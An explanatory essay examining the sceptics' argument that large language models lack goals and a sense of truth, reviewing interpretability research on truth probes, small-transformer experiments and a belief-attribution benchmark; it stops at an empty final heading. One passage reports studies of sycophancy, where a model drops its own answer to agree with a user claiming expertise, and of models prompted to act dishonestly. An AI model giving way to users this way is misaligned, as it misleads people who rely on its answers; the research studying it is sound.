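# Do large language models lack direction and a sense of truth, and will that stop their progress?

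## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies make them by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, using an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. For several years the most dependable way to improve the models has been to scale them up, with more weights, more text and more computing power. One of the main disputes in the field is whether scaling will produce a machine as generally capable as a person.

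One group of sceptics thinks it doesn't, for a reason that has little to do with how well the models currently score on tests. To them a language model is a store of human knowledge with no aims of its own, and people have to sort its true output from its false output. Laid out as numbered premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers train a language model to continue text that people wrote.
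2. This training gives the model knowledge but no goal.
3. Without a goal, or contact with the world, nothing marks one output as right and another as wrong.
4. People therefore have to supply that judgement.
5. So more of the same training cannot produce general intelligence, however large the model.

Different people have contributed different premises, and not all of them hold all five. The wording also matters. For example, "the same training" in premise 5 was a fair description of industry practice a few years ago but is a poor one now.

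### How developers make a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. An automatic procedure looks up which token did come next in the original document and nudges the weights so that this token becomes more probable. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the standard measure of success, called cross-entropy. For a text of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ the total penalty, or loss, is

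$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss for each token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is near zero if that probability was close to 1, and large if the model gave the token a very low probability.

Suppose each word in "Snow is white" is one token, and a model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, "is" 0.5 after "Snow", and "white" 0.25 after "Snow is". The three losses are 3.91, 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to 5.99. If further training raises the probability of "white" to 0.5, its loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. If the document had said "Snow is black", the same rule would have raised the probability of "black" instead, because the formula doesn't refer to the actual color of snow. This part of premise 3 is well founded, but it is a fact about the training rule, and only experiments can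 show whether a model trained this way can tell which sentence is true.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Everything developers do to it afterwards is post-training. They usually begin by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good responses, then move on to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system acts, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers human raters preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it depends on whether the attempt was right, as checked by a program or against an answer key. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the sceptics and their companies, describes RLVR as a gym of automatically marked coding and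 mathematics tasks, and credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. As Lin stresses, post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it isn't a separate layer added to an unchanged model.

An agent is a model inside a loop. Surrounding software treats some of the model's output as actions (a web search, a database query, a command to run), carries them out, and feeds the results into the model's next input. This loop can make a large difference to performance without any change to the model. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

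Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is out of reach according to premise 5, has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The sceptics don't all mean the same thing by the term, and some doubt that it has a clear meaning.

### Who holds which premise

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, states premises 2 and 3 most bluntly. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model has no goal, and that without one there is no right thing for it to say. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that earns reward. Sutton accepts that a mathematics problem supplies a goal, finding the proof, but he doesn't think this carries over to the empirical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. He also expects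 premise 5 to come true, though this is more a forecast than a deduction. He thinks systems that learn from their own experience will overtake those that start from human text.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik reaches premise 3 from research on children. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish two ways of acquiring beliefs. Truth-seeking processes such as perception, causal inference and theory-building form beliefs about the external world and revise them in light of new evidence. Transmission passes beliefs and skills faithfully from one person to another, whether or not the beliefs are true or the skills work. Human culture needs both, but they can conflict. For example, children who watch an adult perform a sequence of actions often copy every step, including steps that plainly do nothing. Yiu and colleagues class language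 models with writing, print and libraries as means of transmission, because nothing in the models' training is designed to seek truth. They also object to the word "hallucination", the usual term for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. They think the word wrongly implies that the model distinguishes true representations from false ones.

They backed the position with an experiment on tools. In one problem, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, choosing among a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a round-bottomed teapot (which would work) and a stove. Over a series of such problems, children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85.2% of the time, adults 95.7%, GPT-4 75.9%, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, 8.9%. The results date from 2023, and the models are now several generations old. Even then, the results were weak support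 for a deep divide, because the gap between GPT-4 and the children is about nine points, less than twice its standard error, while the gap between the two OpenAI models is 67 points. The conceptual distinction doesn't depend on this test, though.

The argument has an important exception. Yiu and colleagues grant that reinforcement learning systems which act on the world and revise their models of it are doing something like truth-seeking. They were criticizing the typical language model of 2023, whose only reinforcement came from human ratings. The economist Tyler Cowen challenged Gopnik on this in October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. He told her that reasoning models now prove theorems and that hallucination rates are plummeting. She replied that such models reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text,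 and that they hallucinate because their training objective "isn't about truth" but about producing what people will like. Her account of the objective describes RLHF well, but it doesn't fit RLVR, where the reward depends on whether the program ran or the answer was correct.

Gopnik's relation to premise 5 is unusual because she rejects the idea of a scale that runs up to AGI, rather than predicting that language models will fall short on it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call the whole discussion of large models as intelligent agents misconceived. They propose seeing the models as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered. In the interview with Cowen, Gopnik also doubted that general intelligence is a single thing, since some mental capacities, such as exploring and getting a known task done, work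 against each other.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, emphasizes contact with the world. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told his audience that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. He says they lack a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that will follow. Sutton makes nearly the same complaint when he says that language models predict what a person would say and not what will happen. LeCun's evidence is mostly about physical tasks. At Davos in January 2026, he said "Language is easy" and pointed to the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere (Fortune, 2026). This evidence bears on whether a language model could run a household,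 but much less on whether it could do a mathematician's or a programmer's job.

The best-known image for premise 4 comes from Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who wrote in December 2023 that hallucination is in some sense all that language models do. He called them "dream machines" whose dreams people direct with prompts, and said we only complain when a dream strays into falsehood. Willison (2023) preserved the remark on his blog, and it has lasted as a slogan, though the rest of what Karpathy wrote has circulated less. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports his caveat that an LLM assistant is more than the bare model, and that developers can reduce its errors by having it look things up, use tools, or compare several of its own answers. Two years later, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy wrote that RLVR had become the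 new major stage of training in 2025, and that models trained with it had developed problem-solving strategies that look to people like reasoning.

Premise 4 describes some real uses well. In an example from Lin, the artist Bennett Miller used an image model to generate more than 100,000 varied pictures for an exhibition, then used his own judgement to choose the twenty or so he showed. But Lin also describes FunSearch, where a language model proposes mathematical constructions and a separate program scores them, so no person has to sort individual candidates. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. Whether that counts as supplying the judgement depends on what "judgement" means, and the argument tends to use the word in more than one sense.

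### Four senses of separating truth from falsehood

The claim that a language model cannot tell true from false could mean four different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

- Encoding: something inside the model differs, in a consistent way, between true and false statements. If the internal activity for "Paris is in France" differs from that for "Paris is in Spain" in the same way as for thousands of other such pairs, the model encodes the difference, whatever it goes on to output.
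- Asserting: the model's answers are true. Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Canberra and not Sydney.
- Checking: given a proposed answer, the model or a system around it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Given the claim that 391 is prime, it finds that 17 × 23 = 391 and rejects the claim.
- Discovering: the system establishes something true that nobody had written down, as FunSearch did with new mathematical constructions.

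One of these can occur without another. A student may know an answer but write down what the examiner seems to want, which is encoding without asserting. Many people can check a proof they could never have found. Yiu and colleagues are making a claim about encoding when they deny that language models discriminate between true and false representations. Sutton's complaint that there is no right thing to say is about checking, or more exactly about having no ground truth (whatever independently settles whether a statement or action was right) to check against during ordinary use. Gopnik is asking about discovery when she asks Cowen whether a model will ever have a novel insight in economics. A low hallucination rate would not settle any of these three issues, because it measures assertion.

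### Three strengths of direction

"No goal of its own" can also mean several things. The weakest kind of direction is pursuing a goal that somebody else has set. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass has direction in this sense if it keeps working until the test passes. A stronger kind is choosing the steps. The same agent might read the error log, suspect a recent change, undo it and run the test again, without anyone having listed those steps. The strongest kind is choosing the goal itself, for instance by concluding that the program solves the wrong problem and that a different one would be worth writing.

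Sutton's concession about mathematics grants that models have the weakest kind of direction, the ability to pursue a given goal, at least when a problem has a clear end point. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to have had the strongest kind, the ability to choose the goal, in mind at Davos. Fortune reports his view that AI will have to produce its own breakthrough conjectures, a "much harder" task than settling existing ones, before it matches human intelligence. Premise 2 is most plausible as a claim about choosing a goal and least plausible as a claim about pursuing a given one. But for premise 3, a goal set by a person is enough to make one output better than another, so the step from premise 2 to premise 3 works only if the model lacks even the weakest kind of direction.

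### What a plateau would be, and a plateau of what

Many people argue over premise 5 as if it were a prediction that progress will stop. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a firm sceptic about language models, used to put it that way too. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects the capabilities of language models to level off before they can radically transform the world. In a correction added in June 2026, he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", and used chess engines to explain why. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. Chess engines show no sign of levelling off, but they still aren't going to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said that language models may or may not keep improving at some things but will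 always be bad at certain others that matter a great deal. One could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would stay at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

A plateau can mean that measured improvement ends, or that improvement continues but never reaches certain abilities. Rising test scores are evidence against the first claim, but they are evidence against the second only if the tests cover the abilities in question. The second claim is therefore harder to refute, which is partly a weakness, because it can be tested only if the person making it names the missing abilities in advance. Byrnes has deliberately kept most of his reasons private because he fears they would help someone build what he is worried about. He has been open about one of them, continual learning, the lasting acquisition of knowledge and skill during use. The comparison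 with chess is also weak in one respect, because AI companies keep adding new kinds of task to the training of language models, while nobody trains the chess engine Stockfish on other tasks such as sports trivia.

This raises the question of what now counts as a language model. A commenter on the original post had already distinguished three positions that "LLMs will never get there" could mean. The first is that the current set-up will fail if developers only make it bigger. The second is that the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, will fail as long as it is trained to predict text. The third is that a language model built as a transformer will fail, but one with some other design or training process will succeed. The issue came up again when Byrnes publicised his correction in 2026. One reader complained of having to work out each time whether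 "LLM" meant only a text predictor or one that had also undergone a great deal of varied reinforcement learning. The reader asked why anyone would argue about the first when companies were obviously pursuing the second. Byrnes replied that by 2026 the term included RLVR, and that his scepticism covered it.

LeCun's remarks widened in the same way. In May 2025, he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). In December, according to the notes for The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), his list of things that would never work included synthetic data, human tutoring in post-training and "new tweaks on RL".

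If premise 5 is only about text prediction, it follows fairly naturally from the first four, but no leading company now relies on text prediction alone. If it is a prediction about real products, the first four premises no longer support it, because RLVR gives the model a goal and a program that checks the result, which premises 2 to 4 said were missing. A defender of this broader reading needs another premise, most likely that reinforcement learning (RL) contributes little. In 2016 LeCun compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies this comparison to today's models, with the caveat that RL may take up a larger share of the computing for agents. Byrnes makes a similar argument in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. According to a reader's summary of that post,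 its central point is that imitation teaches something with every token, while RL needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach anything new.

*RL in Name Only?* raises a more technical objection. In the usual formulation, the "state" that the model responds to is just the text it has written so far. Each action only adds to that text, which makes the problem so degenerate that it hardly needs reinforcement learning. This is close to Sutton's complaint that predicting tokens doesn't change anything in the world. The objection has more force against a model working through a mathematics problem alone than against an agent, because an agent's next input also includes the results of its searches, database queries and tests.

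## How next-word training can come to separate true text from false

The training rule never refers to the facts, but it could still lead a model to separate true statements from false ones if telling them apart makes text easier to predict.

### Why one false statement helps to predict another

A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If this holds, a model that represents the moon landing claim as false can lower its loss by raising the probability of "flat" after "the Earth is".

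They looked for the pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every event as certain, possible, denied and so on. Among events whose labels expressed certainty, 2.09% were labelled false. If those false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This support is weakened by the fact that the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether it actually happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place therefore contains a "false" event. The count shows that denials cluster, but it doesn't show that errors do.

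The size of the possible saving is easier to determine. Ravfogel and colleagues created an artificial language in which every example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute (for example, "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British"). With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, a random generator picks both from a list of $|A|$ possible attributes.

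Now take a model that has memorized all the correct attributes and has to predict the last token. Suppose it uses the first pair to work out whether the example is a true one. In a true example it gives the correct attribute a probability of 1 and pays no loss. In a corrupted example it can do no better than spread its probability evenly, and it pays $\log|A|$. Its average loss is

$$L_{\text{informed}} = (1-\rho)\log|A|$$

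A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreads the remaining $1-\rho$ over the list. In true examples it pays $-\log\rho$, and in corrupted ones it pays $\log|A| - \log(1-\rho)$. When the list is long, the average is

$$L_{\text{hedging}} \approx -\rho\log\rho + (1-\rho)\big[\log|A| - \log(1-\rho)\big]$$

Subtracting the first from the second removes the $\log|A|$ terms and leaves

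$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This quantity is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $\rho$, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. If half the examples are true, identifying whether an example is true or corrupted reduces the loss on its last token by one bit. If 80% are true, the hedging model's loss is 0.32 bits higher than necessary on each true example and 2.32 bits higher on each corrupted one, which averages 0.72 bits. At 99% the average reduction is only about 0.08 bits, and at 100% it is zero. So a model has less to gain from tracking truth when nearly everything it reads is accurate. The gain on real text is smaller than the formula suggests, since one false sentence makes the next only somewhat more likely to be false.

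### How a small transformer does it

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a single-layer transformer on this artificial language and looked at how it used the first pair. The trained model stores a link from each subject to its correct attribute. When the input is "capital of France, Paris", the recalled attribute and the one in the text enter the model's internal vector with opposite signs and partly cancel. With "capital of France, Rome", they don't cancel, so the vector is longer. A standard component called layer normalization then rescales every vector to the same length. This magnifies whatever is left of a short vector, including the model's prediction for the second subject. That prediction is therefore more confident after a true first pair than after a false one.

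They also proved that in this model a linear boundary separates the vectors of true and false examples with the normalization, but not without it. The model only compares the attribute in the text with the one that followed the subject most often in training, so "true" here means "agrees with the majority of the training text".

The ability appears late in training. In a version with 512 subjects, where 99% of the examples were true and training adjusted every part of the model, memorization took about 1,000 batches of training data. The model then gave the memorized attribute a probability close to 1 in true and false examples alike. A linear separation between true and false appeared, quite abruptly, only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence in false examples. Raising the share of true examples delayed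 this step, but it still happened at 99.9%. At 100%, it never happened in the fully trained model. This order makes sense because a model can't detect a departure from the facts until it has stored them.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained small transformers on short English sentences, such as statements about where somebody works. They built the clustering into the data, though, by pairing true sentences with other true ones and false sentences with other false ones. The experiment shows what a model does with clustered falsehoods, but doesn't measure how much falsehoods cluster on the web.

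For that reason, the tests on a model trained on real text matter more. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, sentences about which language a person speaks and measured the probability of the correct last word. That probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted the average activity for false sentences from the average for true ones and added the difference to the model's activity while it was running. The probability of the correct word tended to rise, even after misleading sentences, so the internal difference seems to affect what the model outputs. The researchers think Llama is unlikely to use the same mechanism as their one-layer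 model, because real models have many more parts and real text contains many more kinds of relation.

### When right and wrong answers are equally common

In these experiments, true text was more common than false text. Krestnikov removed this imbalance in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (March 2026), a single-author preprint that he has since heavily revised. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

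The wrong solutions came in two kinds. In the random condition, a generator put an arbitrary mistake into one step. In one of his examples, this could turn the simplified form of $3(2x+5) - 4x$ from $2x+15$ into $2x+11$. In the coherent condition, every solution to the same type of problem used the same false rule. If the rule is that $a(b+c)$ equals $ab+c$, the answer to this example is always $2x+5$.

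Krestnikov's measure is the share of probability that goes to the correct solution, out of the total for the correct solution and every wrong solution that the generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

Since right and wrong solutions are equally frequent, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%. A score clearly above 50% means the model leans towards the correct answer more than those frequencies would explain.

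Earlier work mostly used a simpler test, which checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This test overstates the effect. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, about the average in this corpus, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives 50% to the correct answer and about 4.2% to each wrong one. The correct answer is then more probable than any single wrong answer, with 92% of the pair's combined probability. Yet the model has no preference for the truth, because it also gives 50% to the wrong answers as a group.

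The results for Krestnikov's four sizes of model show how much this matters.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share against all possible random errors | Share against the one random error in the corpus | Pairs in which the correct answer scores better | Share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
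| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The model with 86 million parameters assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, nine points more than the frequencies explain. The pairwise measures overstate this excess by a factor of three to four, putting it at about 28 and 37 points. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, from a different generator, assigned 59.4%. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. Even when Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on a similar corpus without errors, the correct answer received only 64.1%, because the model spread probability over wrong answers it had never seen. With 86 million parameters, a model trained on the error-free corpus assigned 99.7% to the correct answer.

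When the false answers followed a consistent rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. The models gave the true paragraph the better score in 46% to 49% of pairs, which again shows no sign of a preference for the truth.

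### The explanation that failed

Krestnikov first explained the contrast as an effect of compression. Minimizing the loss on a text is mathematically the same as finding a short code for it. A few rules generate all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A consistent false rule is about as compact as the true one, so on this account training should not favor the true one. The explanation also predicts that a more complicated system of errors should lose more probability to the truth.

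He tested this in two ways. In the first, he gave each type of problem several false rules instead of one and chose at random which one applied to each problem. With one false rule, the correct answer won 47% of pairs, and with two it won 79%. This increase was the main evidence in an earlier version of the paper. But the correct answer's share against all the possible errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the two false answers divided the share that one had held before.

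The second test used a single false rule, which added a number from a stored table to the result of a multiplication, so a longer table made the rule longer to describe. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the largest model. Against all the possible errors, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that more complicated errors lose more probability, and now treats compression as his motivation rather than something he has measured. He also can't explain why the correct answer beat the one-entry table at every model size, even though that table is itself a consistent false rule.

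The share did depend on whether the model could predict the error. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors, and close to 50% against a consistent false rule. When Krestnikov chose each false answer by the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct answer still had more probability than the particular false answer in the corpus (65% to 35% in one of the models), and the lower share may only mean that the model was less sure of the right answer. He can't check whether it does, because he kept only ratios and deleted the models.

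Frequency also matters, but differently for the two kinds of error. When 80% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model gave the false answer the better score in 90% of pairs. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer received 36% in the largest of the small models, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give it.

Krestnikov's results come from small models trained on artificial mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. But the results fit well with those of Ravfogel and colleagues. A training rule that makes no reference to truth can still favour it when people who get something right agree with each other and people who get it wrong disagree. Arithmetic slips and misremembered dates fit this pattern. Popular misconceptions and organized propaganda don't, because many people repeat the same false claim.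 Premise 3 of the sceptics' argument, that nothing marks one output as right and another as wrong, is therefore too strong. Agreement within the text provides such a mark, which is often reliable but sometimes misleading.

### Looking for truth inside a model

To find out whether large models end up with such a distinction, researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a clear recipe. Take 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. Run each one through the model and record the activity at the final full stop, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. Subtract the average, and call the result $\tilde h$. Then find the weights $w$ for which

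$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes closest to the labels. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change, and the list of weights $w$ is its "truth direction" at that layer. Finally, try the probe on 478 statements that it hasn't seen.

The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

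*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reviews the early results. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell separated true from false statements with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%. Later that year Marks and Tegmark plotted models' internal activity for simple factual statements and found a clear linear pattern in how the true and false ones were arranged. The directions that separated true from false also carried over from one topic to another. Another method uses no labels and searches for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

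Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences negated with "not". In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may rely on accidental features of those datasets, and they trained theirs on more than 40 to avoid this.

A deeper objection is that a probe might detect something that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, suggest it could be how commonly people hold the belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would think of it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add that researchers supply the true and false labels, so a probe may capture their choices instead of what the model has stored. They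 also want a third category for statements that are neither true nor false according to the model's knowledge. A probe with two categories has to label these true or false, and sometimes does so with high confidence.

The objection is hard to dismiss, since truth and majority opinion were the same thing by construction in the one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues. But negated sentences can test part of it. A probe that only registers how strongly people associate Paris with France should rate "Paris is not in France" as true, because the two names are still associated. Poulis and colleagues saw roughly this in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where probes trained on plain statements scored close to 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negated statements well. Few people write that Paris is not in Australia, so the probe can't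 be relying on the frequency of the sentence there. The model has combined a stored association with the word "not", though that association could still be a popular error.

There is also some evidence on the second candidate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares false statements that people of a past era believed with false statements that they would have rejected. The direction that separates the two groups is almost at right angles to the truth direction, so Llama 3.3 70B and similar models seem to encode what a character would believe separately from what is true. The paper still allows that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

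### Where the probes stop working

Poulis and colleagues made their statements harder step by step. One task uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. These rely on the same facts as the simple statements, but the model also has to count. Probes trained on simple statements did badly on this task. A probe trained on the counting task itself reached 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. Even probes trained on the task started to do worse when the lists had three or more cities.

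Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes did well on sums with one operation, such as $37+15=52$, and probes trained on these sums scored 0.96 on facts about cities. Probes did much worse on sums with two operations and even worse with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" in front of a statement, the truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one without the question. However, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts when the question was included. They tested only models of two to nine billion parameters, probed only the last token, and couldn't rule out that the models encode harder truths in a way that a linear probe misses. The tests also didn't let models work through a sum in writing, which would have given them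 more chances to get it right, so the results apply to what a model registers in one reading and not to what it can work out.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth rather than its difficulty, using five kinds: statements true by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the other four. Probes that had learned only the quirks of their own datasets would probably have done worse.

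The same probes failed almost completely on sycophancy, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed a relevant doctorate and favoured a particular answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at telling cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its own. They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made false statements the expected ones. The probes then tracked neither whether a statement was true nor whether it was expected.

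A probe trained on all kinds of statement at once did well on every kind, including both of these cases. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions that range from those shared by all kinds of statement to those specific to one, and that a probe trained on a single kind picks up a mixture. This would explain why earlier researchers reported both a universal truth direction and a failure to find one.

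Two of their other results bear on the sceptics' argument. First, probes trained on factual truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in base models, but in the chat versions of the same models the score fell to 0.62 for the larger and 0.59 for the smaller. So pretraining produces a fairly unified distinction between true and false, and post-training partly breaks it up. Second, adding a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but adding the general direction made its answers slightly worse. A model may therefore encode truth in general without using it when it answers.

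For simple facts that are common in the training text, the probe results are good evidence that language models tell true representations from false ones, contrary to what Yiu and colleagues claimed. The evidence is weaker for statements that take several steps to check, and it does little to show whether models recognize errors that most of the training text shares.

### Crediting someone with a false belief

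A widely reported study seems to be evidence against this. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The test, called KaBLE, first appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Belief in the Machine*. Its questions are based on 1,000 statements, 500 true and 500 false.

In one task, a speaker states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, as in "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon?" The possible answers are yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, even when the belief is false, because the speaker has just stated it. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model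 R1 fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones.

The models did much better with third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that..."). According to Diario de León's *Las dudas de ChatGPT*, the newer models correctly attributed false beliefs to other people 95% of the time and the older ones 79%. Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models lack a firm grasp of the difference between knowing and believing. A person can believe something false but can't know it, so "Mary knows that it is raining" implies that it is raining, while "Mary believes that it is raining" doesn't.

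The headline result came from asking models whether a speaker holds a false belief. A model that replies "no, because the wall isn't visible from the Moon" has corrected the belief but answered the question wrong. The press summary in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* said nearly the reverse, that the models failed to "correct" the false belief, and many readers took the result to mean that models can't recognize falsehoods. When asked only whether a statement was true, the most recent models were right more than 90% of the time, as Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports.

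Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models. They used another model to judge the written reasoning and found that about 43% of the responses mainly checked the facts. On false beliefs, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. That gap could merely reflect which questions led to fact-checking, so they also changed the instructions. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false beliefs was 48.3% with the original instructions, 80.7% when the prompt forbade fact-checking, and 37.2% when the prompt required it. The models could do the task, but when they failed they were mostly checking the facts instead.

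The speaker's choice of words also changed the result. With "I vaguely remember that...", the models did 50 points better on true claims than on false ones. With "I seriously doubt that...", they did 14 points better on false ones, which makes sense if they were checking facts, since doubting a false claim is reasonable. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims held up when the speaker was 0% to 80% confident but dropped by 18 to 48 points when the speaker was "100% confident".

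Nguyen and Salim also weakened the models' attention to the disputed claim while they were answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The effect was small, mixed or absent in the other nine models. They didn't test the closed commercial models, and an instruction that works in a single exchange may stop working over a long conversation.

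Confusing what a speaker believes with what is true is a real fault. A therapist or a lawyer has to keep track of what a client believes, including the parts that are wrong, and an assistant that can't do this is poorly suited to that work. But only a system that can detect falsehoods could have this fault. A model that couldn't tell true statements from false ones would have scored about the same on true and false beliefs. DeepSeek R1 scored over 90% on true beliefs and 14.4% on false ones, so it sorted most of the statements by whether they were true, although the question was only about what the speaker believed.

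## Why models still state falsehoods

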